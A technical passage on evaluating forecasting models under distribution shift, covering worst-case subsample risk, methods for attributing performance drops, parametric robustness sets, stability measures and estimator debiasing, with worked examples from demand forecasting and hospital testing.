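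Unpredictable noise affects every forecaster in this way. Suppose a perfect demand forecaster makes only random errors, normally distributed with the same spread every day. If the search selects by inputs alone, the worst-case risk equals the average risk at every fraction s, as it should. If it also selects by the outcome, the worst-case risk is 3.2 times the average at s = 0.2 and 5.6 times at s = 0.05. An evaluator who saw only these ratios might conclude that the forecaster was fragile.

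Selection by outcome can also favor the wrong forecaster. At s = 0.2, the accurate forecaster's loss is 0.41, compared with only 0.09 in the actual data, so a rival that always gives a probability of 50% looks better with its constant loss of 0.25. Preferring the rival makes sense if the event rate might rise to 50%. If the rate is more likely to stay near 10%, the evaluator would be giving up a good forecaster to guard against an unlikely change.

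A narrower selection reduces the problem. For example, the sepsis study varied test ordering while holding sepsis status fixed, so the link between tests and sepsis could change without the evaluator selecting individual misdiagnosed patients. But the evaluator must then decide in advance which link might change. Unrestricted selection by outcome was attractive because it avoided that decision.

### Attributing a drop in performance

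After deployment, an evaluator who has collected outcomes can estimate how much of a drop in performance came from a conditional shift. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE, compares the loss before and after on inputs that are common in both places. With μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) for the average loss at inputs x in the evaluation data and in deployment, and S for a distribution of inputs shared by the two, the change in risk is the sum of three terms:

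- E_S[μ_P(X)] − E_P[μ_P(X)], the effect of moving from the old mix of inputs to the shared one;
- E_S[μ_Q(X) − μ_P(X)], the effect of the conditional shift on shared inputs;
- E_Q[μ_Q(X)] − E_S[μ_Q(X)], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one.

The shared distribution weights each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its densities in the evaluation and deployment data. This weight is high only where both densities are high. To estimate the shared distribution, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict from the inputs which dataset a case comes from. If the datasets are the same size, each evaluation case is weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from deployment, and each deployment case in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the evaluation data. Cases that the classifier can easily identify therefore get little weight.

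Suppose the demand forecaster meets more storms, some snow, and households that have installed batteries.

| Kind of day | Evaluation share | Shared distribution | Deployment share | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 76% | 65% | 1 | 6 |
| Holiday | 15% | 16% | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Storm | 5% | 8% | 15% | 10 | 10 |
| Snow | 0% | 0% | 5% | No data | 40 |

The risk rises by 6.10, from 1.75 to 7.85. DISDE attributes 0.28 of this increase to the move to the shared mix, 3.81 to the conditional shift and 2.01 to the move to the new mix, mostly because of snow. The operator should therefore start with ordinary days, where the forecaster needs new data or new inputs such as the number of home batteries.

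Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they already knew. It correctly attributed much of the Maryland drop to a conditional shift. For an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under, it attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Adding older people to the training data raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, the first term was larger, which suggested reweighting the existing data, and doing so raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

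The method needs enough outcomes from deployment to evaluate the forecaster, though not as many as training a new one would require. It therefore can't be used before deployment, when the worst-case figure has to be calculated. The two datasets must also have the same variables and overlapping inputs. The method can't detect a conditional shift on new kinds of input, because there is no earlier loss to compare with. For example, it counts all of the loss on snow days as an input shift, even if home batteries made some of those forecasts worse. The middle term is an average, so a rise in loss on some inputs can cancel a fall on others. The exact split also depends on the choice of shared distribution, although Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices led to similar conclusions.

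In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use Shapley values to divide up the change in performance. This rule from game theory shares a joint result among its contributors by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could be added. Suppose storms replace some ordinary days and rise to 20% of all days, while the loss on ordinary days rises from 1 to 6. The new mix alone would add 1.35 to the risk, the new losses alone would add 4.00, and together they add 4.60. The mix accounts for 1.35 if it changes first but only 0.60 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.975, which leaves 3.625 for the conditional shift (the new losses).

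Any such split also depends on which variables the analyst has. When the inputs left out education, the difference between West Virginia and Maryland counted as a conditional shift, but much of it would count as an input shift if education were included.

### How common conditional shift is

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known count. It uses WhyShift, a collection of datasets the researchers built from US census and traffic records. They applied DISDE to 169 pairs of datasets between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs. The paper's introduction gives this share as 80%, without explaining the difference. The researchers also chose examples to cover a range of cases.

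| Data and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share attributed to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
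| Income, younger to older people in California | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last shift by sampling different ages, because natural shifts in inputs alone were scarce in their data. Input shift was the main cause only in the comparison over time. Most forecasters are used in one place on later data, so the comparisons between states may overstate their exposure to conditional shift. But one comparison over seven years is too little evidence to settle this, and conditional shift affected demand forecasters in 2020 even though they were still used in the same place.

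The 87.2% figure covers only large drops on tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded variables. Liu and colleagues think conditional shift is less likely with images and text, because a picture of a house usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, while a row of census data contains much less of what determines a person's income. They also found little sign of conditional shift between demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, in several standard datasets, where a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group.

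Conditional shift also made it harder to choose among forecasters. Across many versions of 22 methods, accuracy in the original data explained between 4% and 51% of the variation in accuracy in the new data for the table's five comparisons between places. It explained 75% and 84% in the other two rows. By contrast, Gardner and colleagues report a strong linear correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies in TableShift. Their figure pools 15 tasks, so it may partly reflect that some tasks are easier than others in both settings.

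Gardner and colleagues are also more cautious about naming a cause. They describe nearly all real shifts as unknown mixtures of changes in inputs, outcome frequencies and the relation between them. They found that accuracy fell most where the outcome's frequency changed most, but a change in frequency could result from any of the three. Their results also show that accuracy may fall only slightly even when there is an obvious reason for the relation to change. For food stamps, where the rules differ by state, moving to a new region lowered a standard model's accuracy by only 2.4 points.

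*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an expanded version of the WhyShift study. Its August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 training methods. Conditional shifts were still the most common kind. Methods that train a model against a worst-case set of distributions did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the set. This result concerns training, not evaluation, but it is a reason to doubt that mathematically convenient sets resemble the shifts that occur in practice. The two versions share data and researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

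Experiments in the social sciences provide independent evidence. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies from two projects in which research groups at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income and political views. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. The intervals sometimes did worse than ones that ignored distribution shift, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of welfare-to-work programs, in which changes in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

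Yet when they measured both shifts in standard deviations, the conditional shift was usually smaller. The smaller shift can still change the average outcome more if the inputs explain little of the outcome. Suppose the part of the outcome that the inputs predict has a standard deviation of 1, and the rest has a standard deviation of 5. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the first part changes the average outcome by 0.4, but a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the second changes it by 1.0.

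Jin and colleagues used this pattern to build intervals, assuming that the conditional shift, which cannot be observed before the outcomes arrive, was no larger than the measurable input shift. The resulting intervals were reliable and much narrower than those based on a worst-case conditional shift. But they studied average effects, not a forecaster's loss, at sites that were all trying to follow the same procedure. They attribute the pattern to many small, random differences between sites, and warn that it may fail when, for example, one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A new eligibility rule or a redefined outcome is not a small random difference either, and it can change the outcomes without changing the inputs.

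When the relation has changed, a few outcomes from deployment can improve a forecaster considerably. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested 7,650 pairs of US states with three census tasks. They used a language model to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, trained a small neural network on these lists in one state, and then updated the network with 32 labeled cases from the other, using another 32 cases to choose the settings. For predicting public health insurance, the update improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst. An updated network is a new forecaster, so a worst-case figure calculated for the old one no longer applies.

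## How large a shift to assume, and of what form

Even when a deployment changes only the mix of familiar cases, the evaluator must decide how large a change to allow for. The evaluation data are enough to compute a worst-case risk for every fraction s, but not to determine which fraction fits the deployment. The demand forecaster's worst-case risk, for example, is 2.5 at s = 0.5 and 6.5 at s = 0.1. Yu and colleagues say that anyone working on this problem has to make assumptions about the type and degree of shift.

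### One limit for common and rare events

A single fraction also has very different effects on common and rare events. Because the density ratio cannot exceed 1/s, an event's probability can rise from p to at most p/s, or to certainty if p is at least s. At s = 0.2, an event that happens on 20% of days could happen every day, while one that happens on one day in a thousand could happen on at most one day in 200.

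For the demand forecaster, the worst mix at s = 0.2 is 75% holidays and 25% storms, and no country will have a year like that. Yet the same setting excludes a year with storms on 30% of days, which is more plausible. Lowering s to include the stormier year also admits more of the unrealistic ones. Holding the share of holidays fixed rules out years with too many holidays. The worst mix then becomes 60% ordinary days, 15% holidays and 25% storms, and the worst-case risk falls from 4.75 to 3.55. But storms still can't exceed 25% of days at s = 0.2.

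### The laboratory-test example

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows that even a moderate fraction can lead to an implausible worst case. In the paper's simulated hospital, half of the patients have a disease. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model predicts who is sick from whether a patient was tested and, if so, the result. It treats the order itself as a sign of disease, and it is right for 75% of patients.

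The search may select patients by whether they had the test, with disease status held fixed. It must therefore take the same share s of the sick and of the healthy. Let p be the share of patients with a given disease status who had the test. In the subsample, this share can be anything in the range

max(0, (p − (1 − s))/s) to min(1, p/s).

The upper end reaches 1 when s ≤ p, because there are enough tested patients to fill the subsample. The lower end reaches 0 when s ≤ 1 − p, because there are enough untested ones. The sick and the healthy each have a probability of being tested and a probability of not being tested. Every combination of testing rates in the two groups is therefore possible when s is no larger than the smallest of these four probabilities, which is 0.27 in this example.

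The model does worst when healthy patients have the test and sick patients don't, so the search moves the rates in that direction.

| Fraction s | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 15% |

These accuracies assume a perfectly fitted model; Thams and colleagues report 16% for theirs in the last case. At s = 0.2, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Below about s = 0.54, they test healthy patients more often than sick ones, which no hospital would do on purpose. The paper's appendix in one place gives the threshold for the complete reversal as α < 0.27, but the paper's α is the share left out of the subsample, and the derivation gives 1 − α < 0.27, or s < 0.27.

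The same fraction can describe a much milder change in one setting than in another. In the sepsis study, s = 0.39 corresponded to only a doubling of the testing rate, but in the simulated hospital it corresponds to testing 69% of the healthy and 31% of the sick. An evaluator should therefore look at the worst-case subsample itself before deciding whether its fraction is reasonable.

### Bounded changes to named mechanisms

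Thams and colleagues propose changing named mechanisms by bounded amounts instead. A mechanism is the rule by which one variable depends on others, such as how doctors decide whom to test. If a patient of age A and disease status Y (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) has a test with probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). With η(A, Y) for their present value, the new log-odds are

η(A, Y) + δ₀ + δ₁Y.

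δ₀ changes the odds of testing for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change only for the sick. Setting δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0 multiplies everyone's odds of being tested by about 2.7. The testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for the healthy and from 73% to 88% for the sick, who remain more likely to be tested.

The evaluator limits δ₀ and δ₁ and looks for the worst case within those limits. Thams and colleagues imagine doing this in rounds with medical experts. Without limits, the worst case is the reversed hospital, where accuracy is 16%. With δ₁ kept between −1 and 1, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody, and accuracy is 50%. The experts might reject that too. In the last round, δ₁ is zero and the overall testing rate may fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%. In the worst case, testing falls to 49% for the sick and 11% for the healthy, and accuracy falls to 69%.

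The worst-case accuracy therefore went from 16% to 69% without any new data. The higher figure may be right, since the experts know things about hospitals that the data don't contain. But they see each worst case together with its accuracy, and a developer who dislikes the accuracy has a motive to call the shift unrealistic. It would be safer to agree on the limits before calculating any losses.

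Several mechanisms can shift at once, because the joint distribution is a product of conditional distributions and each can have its own shift. Suppose the log-odds of a storm rise by 2, which takes storms from 5% to 28% of days. If the other days keep their proportions, the demand forecaster's risk is 3.75. Suppose also that half of storms used to bring down power lines, with a loss of 18 on those days and 2 on other storm days. If the log-odds of fallen lines in a storm rise by 1, lines then come down in 73% of storms, and the risk is 4.78. Each of these two changes is easy to describe and to argue about, but together they make storm days with fallen lines 8.2 times as common as before, which is beyond the limit at s = 0.2.

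These sets still cannot include new situations. When the log-odds of a test change by δ, the density ratio is

e^δ(1 + e^η)/(1 + e^(η+δ))

for a tested patient, and the same expression without the factor e^δ for an untested one. Both are positive and finite, so nothing possible becomes impossible or the reverse. Thams and colleagues prove that this holds for all their shifts, which they define for a broad class of distributions called conditional exponential families. For a variable with a limited number of categories, this class imposes no restriction. For a continuous variable it does, but the density ratio no longer needs an upper limit. If temperature has a normal distribution and its mean rises by δ standard deviations, the ratio is exp(δx − δ²/2) at a temperature x standard deviations above the old mean. It grows without limit as x grows, so no fraction s covers this deployment, however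 small δ is.

Large ratios make reweighting unreliable, and finding the worst δ is a hard optimization problem. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the exact risk with a quadratic approximation. For a uniform change δ in the log-odds of testing, it is

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + gδ + ½Hδ²,

where g = E_P[p(1 − p)Δ] and H = E_P[p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)Δ]. Here p is the present chance of a test for a patient of a given age and disease status, and Δ is how much higher the average loss is with the test than without it. In the simulated hospital, lowering the log-odds by 1.05 gives an approximate accuracy of 68.2%, close to the true 68.8%. Lowering them by 3 gives 34% when the true figure is 55%.

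Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. They allowed small shifts in eight attributes, such as age, baldness and glasses, described by 31 parameters. In 96 of 100 simulations, the quadratic approximation found a more harmful shift than a search by reweighting. On average, its shifts lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, while those found by reweighting lowered it to 88.9%. The reweighting estimate for the latter shifts was too low, at 82.1%, because the search tended to select shifts whose estimated loss was high by chance. When the limit on shift size was five times as large, the reweighting estimate was 13% and the true accuracy was 60%. The best estimates for large shifts came from finding the shift with the approximation and then measuring its effect by reweighting.

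The images came from a generator that followed the assumed mechanisms exactly, so the experiment tests the calculation, not the choice of mechanisms. Thams and colleagues warn that the result can be misleadingly optimistic if the evaluator leaves out an important change. They regard their approach and the worst-case subsample as complementary. The subsample approach requires less knowledge because it doesn't need a formula for how test orders might change.

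### How far the distribution must move

Stability measures avoid choosing a size of shift in advance. Like the certificate of robustness, they start from the highest acceptable loss, c, and ask how far the distribution must move to reach it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as

I_c = inf_Q D(Q ‖ P), subject to E_Q[μ] ≥ c,

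where μ is the conditional loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over cases drawn from Q. A higher value means a more stable forecaster. Namkoong and colleagues compare the approach with a way of checking studies of cause and effect. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

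The calculation again reduces to a search for one number:

I_c = sup_λ {λc − log E_P[e^(λμ)]}.

The nearest harmful distribution gives each case a weight proportional to e^(λμ), so cases with higher losses gain more weight. For the demand forecaster with c = 5, λ is about 0.30 and the stability is 0.60. The nearest harmful year has storms on 41% of days, while holidays stay at about 15%.

The certificate of robustness for the same limit was 0.175, and its worst year has 71% holidays and 29% storms. This holiday year and the stormy year both have an average loss of 5. The certificate depends only on the largest density ratio, which is 5.7 in the holiday year and 8.2 in the stormy year, so the holiday year counts as nearer. The order is reversed under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over all the days and is 1.61 for the holiday year and 0.60 for the stormy year. The stormy year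 is also the more believable of the two, but the divergence uses no information about weather or calendars, so this need not hold in general.

A value of 0.60 means little by itself and is more useful for comparing forecasters. The alternative forecaster with losses of 1.7, 2.5 and 5 has a stability of 3.0, because its average loss would reach 5 only in a year made up entirely of storm days.

Namkoong and colleagues simulated an analyst in 2015 who had trained two models, gradient-boosted trees and a random forest, to predict whether people would use healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged dramatically in later years. Namkoong and colleagues report that, for this problem and one about queues, the designs that scored as most stable on their measure kept performing well under real and simulated shifts. This supports using stability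 to choose between models with similar average losses, though two problems are limited evidence for a general rule.

The divergence is infinite if Q includes anything impossible under P. Namkoong and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because the measure can work with the losses themselves, which often spread over a long continuous range. A snow day with a loss of 8 is then treated like any other day with that loss. The argument fails for a loss of 40 if losses under the evaluation distribution cannot exceed 10.

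They also credit Gupta and Rothenhäusler with a similar measure, the s-value, which applies to statistical conclusions instead of forecasters. With either measure, someone still has to judge whether the nearest harmful distribution is far enough away.

### Estimating the size of shift from the data

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) try to estimate a plausible size of shift from the evaluation sample. They reason that future data could differ from the whole sample as much as parts of the sample already do. They work with prediction sets, such as a range of demand that should contain the actual value 95% of the time, and measure coverage, which is how often the sets contain the actual value.

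Their procedure picks random directions in the space of inputs, such as a particular combination of temperature and price. Along each direction, it searches for the slice with the worst coverage among those containing at least a chosen share of the sample. It then widens the ranges until, for most directions, coverage in the worst slice reaches 95%. A quicker version uses regression to search for the direction in which the forecasts become least reliable.

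The widened ranges can be translated into a size of shift, ρ. With a divergence equal to half the average of (w − 1)², where w is the density ratio, a range with coverage β on the whole sample has a coverage of at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

under any shift of size up to ρ. Suppose the evaluator has to widen the ranges until they cover 98% of all days before they cover 95% of the worst tenth. Setting the formula equal to 95% gives ρ = 0.023.

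This is a size at which the ranges are still wide enough, and it can be much smaller than the distance to the slice. Moving the whole deployment into that tenth of the inputs is a shift of size 4.5, so a limit on the forecaster's average loss calculated from 0.023 need not hold in the slice that produced it. The coverage guarantee, however, applies to any shift that moves the distribution of forecast errors by no more than ρ, even if the shift isn't only a change in the inputs.

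The evaluator also has to choose the smallest slice, which poses much the same problem as choosing s. Data from a calm year will produce a small estimate of the shift even if the next year is stormy. Cauchois and colleagues call the method well motivated but heuristic. They still have good reason to allow for some shift. When other researchers followed the original procedures to recreate the test sets for two standard image collections, the accuracy of published models fell by 3–15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

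### Rare, large shifts

A size based on average variation can miss a large shift that has happened only a few times. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, addresses this in training. The method uses data from many environments, such as city districts or hospitals. In each environment e, with a share w_e of the data, the squared error splits into the square of the mean error, m_e², and the variance around that mean, v_e. Ordinary anchor regression minimizes

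Σ w_e v_e + γ Σ w_e m_e².

A larger γ protects against larger shifts, but in every direction at once. Suppose 90% of the data come from environments with a shift of size 1 in temperature, and 10% from environments with a shift of size 3 in price. The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, since 0.9 × 1² = 0.1 × 3². Covering the price shift requires γ = 10, which also covers temperature shifts of size 3, three times the largest in the data. The extra protection reduces accuracy in the common environments.

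CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of m_e² with its average over the worst fraction s of the data, weighted by environment. With s = 0.1 and γ = 1, it covers the price shift of 3 but only temperature shifts up to 1. The variances keep their ordinary weights, so an environment doesn't gain weight just because its outcomes are noisy. But the search for a worst-case subsample selects storm days with a loss of 10 whether the loss comes from unpredictable demand or from forecasts that are always too low, even though better use of the same inputs could fix only the second problem.

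Londschien proves the guarantee only for linear models, but also applies the method to New York taxi fares using boosted trees and neural networks. The training data were about six million trips in July 2019, grouped into 261 pickup zones, and the test data were 202,790 trips in April 2020, during the pandemic. For all three types of model, lowering s and γ together reduced the average loss in the worst tenth of zones, weighted by trips, while the overall loss stayed similar. But Londschien matched settings by their average loss in April, so the comparison doesn't show that an analyst could have picked the right ones the previous July.

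Londschien also shows that if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ protects as well as this method and gives less variable estimates. An analyst would have to know something about the shape of that distribution to choose between the two, and there are few examples to learn it from when shifts are rare.

### Many small random changes

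All of these methods guard against an adversary who knows the forecaster's weaknesses. Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue instead that real shifts often consist of many small random changes, which are as likely to help the forecaster as to harm it and partly cancel out.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Divide the demand forecaster's year into 100 equal groups of similar days: 80 ordinary, 15 holiday and 5 storm. Multiply the frequency of each group by an independent random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting change in risk has a standard deviation of about

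0.5 × 2.02/√100 = 0.10,

where 2.02 is the standard deviation of the conditional loss. The risk will usually stay between about 1.55 and 1.95. An adversary who may change the frequencies by the same amount, as measured by the average squared change, can raise the risk by 0.5 × 2.02 = 1.01, to 2.76. The movement is equally large in both cases, but the adversary's has ten times the effect because all of it favors days with high losses.

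The random model depends heavily on the changes being independent. Changes cancel less when they share a cause, as when a stormy winter makes all five storm groups more common. If the groups within each kind of day share a single random factor, the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to about 0.38, still well below the adversary's 1.01.

The replicated experiments that Jin and colleagues analyzed are the best support so far for treating shifts as random, though only for sites that try to follow the same procedure. A random model is better suited to estimating the likely loss at another site of the same kind. A new testing policy or a pandemic affects many cases in the same direction and can expose a forecaster's weak point even if no one intends it to. If a deployment could bring one large, coordinated change like these, the random model's narrow range would be falsely reassuring.

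### The worst case for a decision

The worst case depends on the loss as well as on the size and form of the shift. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) studies forecasts that help to allocate a scarce resource, and gives the example of an emergency room with two types of patient. The first type has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. The second is easier to predict, but only some of these patients need the treatment. A search for the highest prediction error fills the room with the first type, where mistakes do little harm because so few patients need the treatment. Deciding whom to treat is harder with the second type, even though the forecasts for each patient are better.

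The loss from such a decision depends on the whole group, not on each person separately. If a clinic has one treatment and two patients, ranking them wrongly does harm only if one needs it and the other doesn't. Ren and colleagues therefore measure the loss for each group by comparing the allocation with the best one possible if the outcomes were known. They also let the distribution shift both in which groups occur and in which people are in each group. Patients who arrive on the same day may have the same seasonal illness, so treating them as independent draws from one population would miss part of the shift.

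Finding the worst case is then much harder than ranking cases by their losses. Ren and colleagues use an approximate algorithm that is guaranteed to reach at least about 37% of the best possible value. On groups of eight people, which are small enough for a standard solver to handle, it mostly reached more than 80% of the solver's result.

They tested the approach on US census data, with each state as one group. The models predicted employment, income, or whether income was above $50,000, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to target help at people who were unemployed or on low incomes. For each model, they found the worst shifts for ordinary measures of error and for several measures of the decision. One of these, called top-k, counts how many people in need receive one of k available places. They then scored each worst-case distribution by all the other measures that applied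 to the task.

For models that classified people by income, the worst-case shift for accuracy produced, on average, only 14% of the top-k loss produced by the worst-case shift for top-k. An evaluator who had searched for the lowest accuracy would have greatly underestimated how bad the allocation could get. The worst-case shift for cross-entropy gave the most weight to people whom the model had confidently misclassified. The worst-case shift for a measure of racial fairness also gave high weight to some people whom the model had classified correctly, because serving one group well widened the gap with a group it served badly.

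The 14% figure comes from one pairing of measures in one task, and all the shifts were simulated. But the algorithm may have missed the true worst case for top-k, which would make the share even smaller.

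## Rare failures and the limits of a finite sample

Worst-case risk is defined over the whole evaluation distribution, but an evaluator has only a sample from it. A shift in the assessed set can therefore have no effect on the calculated risk if the sample contains too few of the relevant cases, or none.

### Conditions too rare to appear

Suppose a hospital's forecaster always fails for patients with a certain metabolic disorder, which affects one patient in 100,000. These patients are possible under the evaluation distribution, unlike intensive care patients in an emergency department's records. But the probability that a sample of 10,000 independent cases contains none of them is

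(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of evaluators with samples of this size would see no sign of the problem. Over a million forecasts, the hospital would treat about ten of these patients.

A sample without failures also leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose the evaluator finds no failures in 10,000 independent cases. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is a 95% upper bound. That still allows 300 failures in a million forecasts. For n cases the bound is about 3/n, so the evaluator would need about three million cases without a failure to bring it down to one in a million. (Cases that depend on each other, such as several days of the same storm, provide less evidence than their number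 suggests.)

These bounds apply only if the mix of cases stays the same. The assessed shifts can make some cases up to 1/s times as common, so they can multiply the failure rate by up to 1/s. At s = 0.2, the bound rises from 300 failures in a million to 1,500.

How much this matters depends on the loss. With the Brier score, being completely wrong on cases that make up one in 100,000 of the evaluation distribution adds at most 0.00005 to the risk at s = 0.2. With squared error, a loss of 100,000 on the same cases would add 5. If a single failure would be a disaster, a low average loss provides little reassurance.

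### Estimating the conditional loss

Even when the sample contains the relevant cases, the evaluator has to estimate their conditional loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this with a loss model, a second model that predicts the forecaster's loss from the selection variables. When no variables are held fixed, the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues works as follows.

1. Divide the sample into K equal parts and set one aside. The sepsis study used ten parts.
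2. On the other parts, train the loss model μ̂ to predict the observed losses with the smallest squared error. Almost any machine learning method will do.
3. On the same parts, find the cutoff η̂ that a share s of the predicted losses exceeds.
4. On the part set aside, average the tail of the predictions: η̂ + (1/s) × the mean of (μ̂ − η̂)₊.
5. Correct for prediction error by adding (1/s) × the mean of ĥ(ℓ − μ̂), where ℓ is the observed loss and ĥ is 1 for cases with a predicted loss above the cutoff and 0 for the rest.
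6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K results.

With held-fixed variables, step 3 needs a separate cutoff for each of their values, which the evaluator can estimate by quantile regression.

Suppose the loss model for the demand forecaster predicts a loss of 8 on storm days, where the true average is 10, and is right about all other days. At s = 0.05, step 4 gives 8. In step 5, the evaluator finds that observed losses on the selected days average 2 more than predicted, and corrects the figure to 10.

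Holding out part of the sample prevents a different error. A flexible loss model can memorize its training losses, including those that were high only by chance. If the evaluator computed the tail average on the same cases, this noise would inflate the estimated worst-case risk, as it does when the search selects cases by their outcomes.

A little algebra shows what the correction achieves. Apart from sampling error, steps 4 and 5 together give

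η̂ + (1/s) E_P[ĥ(μ − η̂)],

where μ is the true conditional loss. The predicted losses have canceled out and now matter only through the choice of cases. If the evaluator selects exactly a share s, the expression equals the true average loss of the selected cases. A poor loss model can still select the wrong cases, but small errors mostly confuse cases near the cutoff, and exchanging those hardly changes the average.

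For this reason the loss model can be much less precise than the final figure. Both papers require its error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/3) as the sample size n grows, and both conclude that the error in the worst-case risk then shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average. Halving an error takes about eight times as many cases at the first rate but only four times as many at the second. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) develops the same kind of correction to estimate how a policy affects the people it harms most, and applies it to a hypothetical change in French job-search counseling. The change had a small average benefit but harmed a substantial part of the population.

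### The dispute over the cutoff

Li and colleagues argue that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is not debiased. An estimator is debiased if small errors in its intermediate estimates affect the result by an amount that shrinks faster than the errors themselves. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cutoff on the other parts and apply it to the part set aside. Li and colleagues instead choose the cutoff in step 4 by minimizing the dual formula on the part set aside, and use a cutoff from the other parts only to select cases for the correction.

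According to Li and colleagues, carrying the cutoff over makes it a second intermediate estimate that needs its own correction. As far as they can tell, the proof that the estimator is debiased is incorrect. For example, they say it relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivatives of optimized quantities, although the formula in question contains no optimization.

The question is whether a small error in the cutoff changes the worst-case risk in proportion. The derivative of the dual formula with respect to η is

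1 − (1/s) P(μ > η),

which is zero at the correct cutoff, because exactly a share s of cases lies above it. The appendix to Subbaswamy and colleagues' paper uses the same fact to cancel the effect of the cutoff. Suppose the conditional loss is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and s = 0.2. The correct cutoff is 8 and the worst-case risk is 9. With a cutoff of 7.5 or 8.5, the formula gives 9.063. Halving the error in the cutoff, to 7.75 or 8.25, reduces the error in the result to a quarter, and the formula gives 9.016.

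On this calculation, Subbaswamy and colleagues are right about their estimator, and the cutoff needs no further correction. Their proof does have a gap. It treats the selection rule as if it changed gradually from the true version to the estimated one, although each case is either in or out. The affected terms still average to zero, because the cases that change sides are those at the cutoff. The use of Danskin's theorem is also defensible, since (x)₊ is the maximum of x and 0. The criticism therefore seems to apply more to how the proof is written than to its conclusion.

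The argument requires that few cases tie at the cutoff, and both papers assume this. For the demand forecaster at s = 0.1, the cutoff is 3 and all the holidays tie there. Raising the cutoff to 3.5 raises the result from 6.5 to 6.75, and raising it to 4 raises the result to 7, so the error is proportional to the change in the cutoff. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a little random noise to the predicted losses. This changes the true worst-case risk by at most the largest possible noise value, which was 0.00001 in the sepsis study.

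### Small fractions and smoothed losses

Both estimators become less reliable as s shrinks. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that their variance estimate contains a factor of 1/s², so a small s may require a large dataset. The actual variance often grows at a rate closer to 1/s, because only a fraction s of the cases falls in the tail. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for a sample of 10,000, assuming that the losses within the subsample have a standard deviation of 5 and that the evaluator already knows the cutoff.

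| Fraction s | Cases in the subsample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | ±0.2 |
| 0.05 | 500 | ±0.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | ±1.0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | ±3.1 |

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. In the sepsis study, which held sepsis status fixed, the subsample at s = 0.1 contained only about 21 patients with sepsis.

Evaluators get some warning from a wide margin, but none from a loss model that is too smooth. Most machine learning methods use regularization, which discourages a model from fitting small irregularities in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that this can smooth over improbable regions with high losses, making the estimate of worst-case risk too low.

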